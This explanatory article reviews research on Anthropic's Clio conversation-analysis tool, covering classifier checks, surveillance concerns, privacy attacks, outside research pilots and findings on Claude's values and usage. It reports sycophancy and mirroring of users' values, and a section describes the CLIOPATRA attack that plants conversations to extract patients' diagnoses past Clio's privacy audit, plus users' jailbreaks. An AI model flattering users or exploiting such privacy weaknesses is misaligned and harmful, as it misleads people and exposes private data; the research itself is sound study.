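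The team also used Clio to check Anthropic's safety classifiers, which automatically flag harmful conversations. Claude rated 500,000 conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, and the team compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was r = 0.71, so each measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other (0.71² ≈ 0.50).

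The disagreements were more useful. The classifiers raised false alarms about people who wanted help with their CVs, possibly because CVs contain a lot of personal information. They also flagged harmless programming questions about security and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. In other clusters, they missed material that broke the rules. The team treated Claude's ratings as correct in this comparison, after finding a correlation of 0.84 between Claude's ratings and people's on the 200 conversations that reviewers had read. Some of the apparent classifier errors may therefore have been Claude's errors.

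Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so it is poorly suited to finding a single case of extreme misuse. Abuse may have occurred even if a run finds no sign of it.

### Is it surveillance?

A tool like Clio would be very useful to a company or government that wanted to monitor people's conversations. People used to have some protection because nobody could read that much text, but Clio can process 100,000 conversations for about $50. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that such a system could threaten privacy and civil liberties, and that some users may find its existence invasive. They reply that the underlying techniques were already common and that society needs to know how people use and misuse AI. They also point to limits on who can see the data and how long Anthropic keeps it, their consultations with civil liberties experts, and their decision to publish the design instead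 of using it in secret.

In the safety version, Anthropic removes two of the layers, and the same method can then lead back to individuals. Only company policy and access controls limit what staff can use it for. Others can build such tools, but that doesn't protect Claude's users from misuse by Anthropic. The developer jxnl, for example, offers *Kura*, an open-source library inspired by Clio, to businesses that want to know what their chatbot's users need.

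Anthropic can change such limits. The 2024 paper listed Clio's lack of support for analysis by geography as one of its safeguards, but by October 2026 Anthropic was using Clio to report on conversations in the United States. Nobody can be identified by their country alone, but users had no say in the change.

Technology could reduce the need for trust by letting outsiders verify how a system processes data. *Toward Provably Private Insights into AI Use* (Tandon, 2026) presented a Google system that does this by combining differential privacy with secure hardware. Anthropic has published detailed descriptions of Clio but not the code, so Liu and colleagues had to build a simplified copy for their comparison.

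### Attacks on a copy

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) built their own copy of Clio and tried to extract private information from it by planting conversations in the data. They generated 100 realistic medical conversations and added them, one at a time, to 1,000 real ones from WildChat, a public dataset of conversations between people and AI models. The attacker, who knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, tried to learn the diagnosis from the cluster descriptions.

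The attack succeeded in 39% of cases when the copy ran on Claude models. A model that made an educated guess without seeing the descriptions was right in 22%. The researchers then ran Clio's audit on clusters that had revealed a diagnosis, including some from copies built on other companies' models. The audit caught none of them and gave the top privacy score to more than half.

The attack was much weaker on larger datasets. In another test, the attacker knew five symptoms, enough to guess correctly half the time. The attack's success rate was 63% with 1,000 conversations, 54% with 10,000 and 52% with 100,000. Anthropic's published studies usually use more conversations than that, so the average user's risk from this attack appears small. But Annamalai and colleagues argue that privacy protection should be judged by its worst case, and they extracted two patients' diagnoses even from the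 largest dataset. The attacker could also tell which answers came from the descriptions, and those answers were always correct.

The same attack did no better than guessing against Google's differentially private system at ε = 25. But the formal guarantee at that setting is extremely weak. It allows the probability of a result to change by a factor of e²⁵, or about 72 billion, so the guarantee alone cannot explain why the attack failed. The system also lost substantial useful detail, such as coverage of topics. Kairouz works at Google and co-wrote both papers.

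Simpler defences also reduce how much can be published. *CanaryBench* (2026) tested a basic clustering system by planting made-up secrets in artificial conversations. A minimum cluster size and automatic redaction reduced the number of clusters the system could publish from 54 to 32.

In *Research highlight*, the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines argues that developers of systems that claim to preserve privacy should specify what kinds of attacker those systems can withstand, just as inventors of new encryption methods must if they want to be taken seriously. Desfontaines adds that the attack took place only in laboratory conditions, and that Clio might not need differential privacy in practice, since Anthropic was not sharing the data publicly and took only a sample of conversations.

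### Letting outsiders ask the questions

That August, Anthropic released data from three outside studies and published an analysis of possible attackers. The studies came from the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes this pilot, which began in February. Anthropic chose groups it already knew and paid for the runs.

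Each group wrote its own facets and tested them on WildChat, where it could compare the results with the original conversations. After a legal and privacy review, Anthropic ran the facets on about 250,000 conversations per group, all from consumer accounts in April and May 2026. METR's sample came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and included only users who had agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models. The researchers received cluster descriptions and counts but never saw these conversations. The contracts gave Anthropic only narrow review rights, so the researchers could publish unflattering findings.

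Before handing over the results, Anthropic's staff read every cluster description and redacted or removed some:

| Group | Source of conversations | Clusters redacted or removed | Conversations in those clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Claude.ai | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | Claude.ai | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | Claude Code | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Anthropic staff shared most of the clusters that showed people misusing Claude, but withheld details of how users had evaded its safeguards. They told the researchers the reason for each change. Anthropic removed one facet entirely because it strongly suspected that a badly worded question had produced misleading descriptions, and Oxford's figure omits that facet.

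These terms gave the groups freedom over their questions and conclusions, but they still had to trust Anthropic for the data. They could not see what it had removed or check descriptions against the original conversations. Testing on WildChat helped only partly, because its users tend to be more casual and creative than Claude's, and some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude conversations.

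Anthropic also gave the clusters to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, whose researchers had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users. They identified no one, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description had kept distinctive phrases from the software. This didn't expose any individual, since many unrelated people used the project. Anthropic still plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially and change how Claude writes the descriptions.

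The result is reassuring about ordinary attempts to identify people from published clusters. But Anthropic had earlier published fuller data, transcripts of interviews with professionals, after redacting some details. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) showed that a language model with web search could often match a scientist's account of a project in those transcripts to a published paper. Li, who carried out the work, told Northeastern Global News (2026) that the first results came within a day of the release. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to publication.

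The Imperial test could not settle whether planted conversations are a danger, because the researchers received finished clusters and could not add anything to the data. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward. An attacker would not know a study's dates or questions in advance, and the planted conversations would have to survive random sampling and automated and human review. The sampling is a serious obstacle, although Annamalai and colleagues suggest an attacker could compensate by planting more conversations. Their results give little reason to rely on the automated review. Anthropic's analysis covers only the data it publishes, so it does not address the worry about how the company might use Clio internally.

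### How to read a cluster

Along with the data, Anthropic published the advice it had given its partners on interpreting the results. The first warning is about questions that force an answer. If the facet is the user's attitude to running, Claude may decide that someone who wanted book recommendations dislikes running, since reading is a stationary activity. If the facet is what Claude did wrong, Claude will find some fault, however small, in every conversation. Researchers should therefore include an option such as "nothing notable".

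Cluster names can also make behaviour sound worse than it was. Claude is instructed to describe harmful content specifically and to slightly favour clusters that clearly show harm. This helps safety staff, who would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a real problem. But in a research study, it can lead Claude to label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" and simple agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy".

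Cluster sizes are also unreliable. Two runs on the same data will produce different clusters, and small changes in Claude's wording can split one topic into several. Each conversation goes into only one cluster, although about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover more than one topic. To measure how common something is, Anthropic recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories and using the clusters to see what each category contains.

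The published accuracy figures apply only to facets about the topic of a conversation. The 2024 paper did not validate facets that require Claude to judge how a model behaved or how a user felt, and Anthropic tells researchers not to cite the paper's figures to support such findings. For example, a Clio study could accurately estimate how many people asked for legal help but misjudge how many of them were frustrated with the answer.

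## What have the conversations shown about Claude's values and people's use of AI?

For *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), the Societal Impacts team used Clio to study which considerations Claude's answers favoured in real use when a question had no single right answer. A student who asks for career advice, for example, may get an answer that puts financial security first or one that puts personal fulfilment first. The percentages below describe models that Anthropic has since replaced, mainly Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

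### From 700,000 conversations to 3,307 values

The researchers defined an AI value as a consideration about what is good or desirable that appears to influence a response. For example, if a user complains that their job doesn't suit them, Claude expresses "personal agency" by suggesting they reshape the role, or "professional growth" by suggesting they use the time to build new skills. The definition covers only what a reader could see in the response, not the model's inner nature.

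"Values in the Wild" started with a random sample of 700,000 Claude.ai conversations from one week in February 2025. Many requests, such as one for the capital of France, leave little room for values, so the researchers had a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rate each conversation from 1 (purely objective) to 4 (purely subjective). They kept those rated 3, such as planning a holiday in Italy, or 4, such as deciding whether to become a vegetarian. This left 308,210 conversations, or 44% of the sample.

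Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each conversation and described each of the AI's values in one to four words. The researchers instructed it to look for places where the AI endorsed the user's values, raised considerations the user had not mentioned, or redirected a request. For users, the researchers counted only values that people stated outright, to protect their privacy. If someone said a reunion should strengthen the family, they counted "family bonds" as a value, but they would not guess at further values from a question about the cost of a campground.

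The process produced 3,307 different AI values, with an average of four mentions per conversation. Clustering software grouped them into five families, and the researchers edited the names by hand.

| Family | Share of all value mentions | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% | efficiency, quality, use of resources |
| Epistemic | 22.2% | logic, rigour, sound knowledge |
| Social | 21.4% | relationships, community, respect |
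| Protective | 13.9% | safety, security, preventing harm |
| Personal | 11.1% | growth, autonomy, self-expression |

The most common individual values were helpfulness (in 23.4% of the subjective conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). These results mostly show that Claude did what people asked, since such labels can apply to very routine help. In an example from the paper's appendix, a user in the WildChat dataset wanted a shorter title for an online listing of artificial desserts, and the AI supplied one. The software classed this as a subjective conversation and recorded helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence. Huang and colleagues considered excluding ordinary good service like this, but kept it because it makes up so much of what Claude expresses.

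The rarest values were more useful to Anthropic. "Dominance" and "amorality", for example, appeared in a tiny fraction of conversations, concentrated in a few kinds of task. This suggested that some users had found jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its training, and the team passed the cases to safety staff.

### Which values went with which requests

To find out whether a value was typical of a particular task, the researchers compared how often the two occurred together with how often they would by chance. They used a statistic called the adjusted residual:

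r = (O − E) ÷ √(E × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂))

O is the observed number of overlaps, E is the number expected if the task and the value were unrelated, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares of conversations with the task and with the value.

Suppose that 500 of 10,000 conversations are about relationship advice, and that Claude expresses the value "healthy boundaries" in 200 of the 10,000. If the topic and the value were unrelated, we would expect 5% of those 200 to be about relationship advice, so E is 10. If 40 of them are, then r = 30 ÷ √(10 × 0.95 × 0.98), or about 9.8.

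The researchers tested 3,307 values against each task. At the usual 5% significance level, which corresponds to a residual of about 2, about 165 of them would pass by chance, so the researchers raised the threshold to 4.33. The invented example easily exceeds it.

A value can have a high residual without being common. In the example, 460 of the 500 conversations about relationships don't show "healthy boundaries". The residual also grows with the amount of data, so ten times as many conversations in the same proportions would raise it from 9.8 to about 31. Huang and colleagues treat the link between "historical accuracy" and discussions of controversial events (a residual of 24.55) as stronger than the link between "creative collaboration" and writing science fiction (20.73). Both links are very unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between the residuals may partly reflect how many conversations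 each is based on.

In real conversations, "healthy boundaries" was typical of Claude's relationship advice, and "human agency" of its discussions about the ethics of technology. The values Claude expressed also varied with the user's. It tended to respond to "efficiency" with "efficiency", but to "deception" with "honesty" and "harm prevention". "Deception" came up mostly when people were trying to obtain harmful or explicit material. Claude treated some values differently in different settings. It was unusually likely both to strongly support "creative freedom" and to resist it, probably because people appeal to it when they plan a career as well as when they want violent content.

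### Support, resistance and flattery

Claude 3.5 Sonnet also classified how the AI responded to each user's values. It labelled 28.2% of the subjective conversations as strong support, 14.5% as mild support, 9.6% as neutral acknowledgement and 5.4% as resistance. It labelled 6.6% as reframing, in which the AI accepted the user's underlying concern but offered a different perspective. Reframing was most typical of conversations about mental health and relationships.

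These figures add up to 64.3% because the classifier found no user values for Claude to respond to in the remaining conversations. Where it did find some, Claude supported the user's values about 66% of the time and resisted them about 8%.

Another measure in the same paper found users expressing values much less often, in only 45.1% of conversations. For that measure, Claude listed users' values directly and could include only explicit statements, while the classifier also considered values that the user "strongly implies". In about 59,000 conversations, then, Claude may have been supporting or resisting values that the stricter measure did not count. The 66% figure therefore depends on Claude's guesses about what users cared about.

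In about a fifth of the supportive conversations where a user stated a value, the software listed the same value for Claude. The rate was 1.2% when Claude strongly resisted. Huang and colleagues call this mirroring and leave open whether it is appropriate responsiveness or sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The published totals don't separate cases where Claude should go along with the user, such as a request for a concise email, from cases where it may need to disagree, such as when a user wants confirmation of a bad decision. The method also makes some mirroring inevitable, since the prompt told Claude to count helping users achieve their values as one of the AI's own values.

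The results on resistance have a similar problem, because the classifier's instructions counted any refusal as strong resistance. So the finding that Claude strongly resisted "rule-breaking" partly means that it refused requests that broke the rules. Claude also stated its values more openly when it resisted, and the researchers suggest that such moments may reveal its core priorities. But Claude usually explains a refusal, and explanations naturally mention principles, whether or not those principles caused the refusal. The same caution applies to text Claude writes for others, such as a prayer. The software may list "religious devotion" as a value there, but the researchers themselves doubt that Claude can be said to hold it.

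### Claude as the judge of Claude

Claude models assigned all these labels by reading conversations with Claude. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to be helpful may be more likely to see helpfulness. They argue that such a model may also be better at recognising the principles behind Claude's answers.

Six people checked the labels for 80 conversations and accepted the AI values in 79 of them (98.8%). This result is less conclusive than it sounds. Users had submitted these conversations as feedback, so they were not a random sample of the 308,210. The reviewers also saw Claude's labels before judging them, which makes agreement easier than if they had labelled the conversations independently. Nobody tested whether the reviewers agreed with one another. They accepted fewer of the labels for type of response (90%), and found it particularly hard to tell mild support from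 strong.

The paper partly repeats the analysis on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model released that February. That model shared eight of its ten most common values with 3.5 Sonnet and strongly supported users' values at almost the same rate. Claude 3 Opus, an older and larger model, strongly supported users' values in 43.8% of conversations and strongly resisted them in 9.5%, compared with about 28% and 2–3% for the Sonnet models. The researchers concluded that Opus was more "values-laden", even when they compared similar tasks.

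Their tables support only half of this. In creative writing, Opus strongly supported users more often than the Sonnet models did, but it strongly resisted them less often, in 7.9% of conversations, compared with 9.4% in the main sample, which was mostly 3.5 Sonnet, and 10.5% for 3.7 Sonnet. In software development, it gave strong support less often than either and never strongly resisted. Its high overall rate of resistance may therefore reflect what people used it for.

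Anthropic researchers later examined the worry about flattery more directly. They ran Clio on 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, about 60% of them with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, to look for signs that Claude might be undermining people's own judgement. The risk was about eight times higher in personal areas, such as relationships and health, than in technical work. This does not contradict the 2025 results, because the researchers measured something else, but it suggests that supportive answers need the closest scrutiny in conversations where values matter most.

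### From values to jobs

Members of the team also helped start the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on the work people do with Claude. The first report, published in February 2025, lists Kunal Handa, Alex Tamkin and Miles McCain as its first three authors. They used Clio to match a million Claude.ai conversations from December 2024 to O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks involved in each occupation. Because O*NET contains thousands of tasks, Claude chose a broad category first, then a narrower one, and finally a single task. Human checkers judged 86% of the final choices correct.

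About 36% of occupations had some use of Claude in at least a quarter of their tasks. The people using it did not necessarily work in those occupations, since a tenant who wants help understanding a lease may count towards a lawyer's tasks. The figure also does not mean that Claude could do 36% of jobs.

The report also divided conversations into automation, where people hand Claude a task with little further input, and augmentation, where they work through it with Claude, learn from it or have it check their work. Axios, in *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025), reported 57% augmentation and 43% automation. Clio could not track what users did after a conversation ended, so someone who asked for a draft and then spent an hour rewriting it could still count as automating the task.

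The Index now belongs to Anthropic's Economic Research team, whose web page, *Economic Research*, lists the reports among its work. Deep Ganguli and Handa were still among those named on the fourth report, which Anthropic (2026) published in January. In the November 2025 conversations used for that report, augmentation had fallen to 52%, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*.

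The June 2026 report does not directly update the original figures for the overall split or the share of occupations. Instead, Anthropic (2026) compared products by how much Claude decided for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code averaged 0.37 points more than ordinary chat and Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer office tasks. About two-thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more to Claude Code when doing the same kind of work. For example, people typically exchanged 13 rounds of messages with Claude to produce a blog post in chat or Cowork, but wrote a single prompt in Claude Code. The early split described only chat, so it would miss much of this change.

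For the same report, Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to samples of their conversations. People who automated more were more optimistic about AI's effect on their pay, job security and chances of finding work. They reported learning from AI about as often as others did. However, people who are enthusiastic about AI may delegate more to it, and people are poor judges of whether their skills are fading. The survey also left out infrequent users, and only 12% of the linked respondents were women.

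### How long do people leave Claude alone?

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), another Anthropic study, examined Claude's work as an agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. In Claude Code, a turn lasts from the user's instruction until Claude stops working. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, quotes the finding that the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile was about 42 minutes, according to a passage quoted by Ftrain.

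METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. The figures do not conflict, because METR measured how long a task would take a person, while Anthropic measured how long Claude worked in sessions where people could interrupt and Claude could stop to ask questions.

New users let Claude act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 50%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude almost twice as often. They may have stopped checking every action and instead watched for trouble. Some of the difference may also come from cautious or disappointed users giving up, which would leave more trusting users in the experienced group.

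In *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic's economists found a similar division of labour in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. People with more expertise in the subject got more work out of Claude per instruction.

### What the outside groups found

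The three groups in Anthropic's 2026 pilot wrote their own questions about more recent conversations. Stanford's paper came out in November. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Claude rate the stakes of each of 249,834 Claude.ai conversations. They called a task consequential if it affected outsiders, was hard to undo or could do serious damage inside an organisation, and high-stakes if a mistake could have severe consequences.

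Anthropic (2026) summarised the result by saying that over half of Claude conversations involve consequential tasks. The paper's figure is 56%, but it covers only conversations that contained a task to assess. Since 34% of all conversations contained none, the share of all conversations is about 37%. That is still a lot of serious work, especially in legal and financial guidance, where about 24% of conversations were high-stakes.

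People led the work in 72% of conversations. Claude did most of it in 18%, but that share was 59% for making presentations and 5% for personal medical guidance. The sample excluded Claude Code and Cowork, so these figures are weak evidence of how people use agents.

Users generally took more care when more was at stake. Conversations grew from an average of 6.5 turns for trivial tasks to 12.4 for high-stakes ones, and the share of users who took Claude's output unchanged fell from 21% to 13%. But people also reworked the output less often in high-stakes tasks than in consequential ones, and more often asked Claude to explain it. Shao and colleagues interpret this shift in two ways, and their data don't show which is right. In their results, they describe it as close scrutiny before people rely on an answer, but in their conclusion they warn that it may weaken human oversight where it matters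 most.

About half of all conversations (49.7%) contained friction, defined broadly as anything that slowed the user down. In 42% of those cases, both the user and Claude contributed, usually because a vague request led to a misunderstanding. Friction could be useful. When users challenged Claude's reasoning, Claude rated 81.5% of the conversations as ending productively.

The accuracy of these ratings is uncertain. For each question, the Stanford researchers compared Claude's labels with their own on ten WildChat conversations. Agreement began at 56%, and they rewrote the instructions until it reached 100% on the same ten. That final figure doesn't show how well the instructions worked on the other quarter of a million conversations.

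Oxford and METR have released only preliminary findings, through Anthropic, and neither group appears to have published a full paper on the pilot data as of early December 2026. The Oxford group found that people were more positive when Claude was warm, pushed back when it refused or disagreed, and became more intellectually engaged when it was eccentric. These patterns don't show that Claude's manner caused people's moods, because a friendly user may also draw out a warmer reply. Claude also rated both sides of each conversation, so its overall impression of the exchange could have made the two ratings more alike than they should have been.

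METR is estimating how much time coding agents save. It had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken without AI, then compared the estimate with the time people spent. The sample covers the weeks before and after the release of a new Claude model, and early results suggest newer models save more time. Claude's estimates correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of developers. But estimates that were always double the true time would correlate just as well and would greatly exaggerate the savings.

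METR had already met this difficulty in *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), which covered seven of its technical staff and checked the AI's estimates against only 34 known times. METR concluded that the method probably overstated the time saved, partly because specialists do their usual tasks faster than the typical experienced engineer whose time the AI was estimating.

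In a separate METR experiment, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers avoided such guesses by randomly assigning participants to one of two Claude models and giving everyone eight hours to make the same program run faster. Participants with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved with Opus 4.6 in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. This agrees with the early results from the Claude Code conversations, although it comes from a small pilot with a single task.
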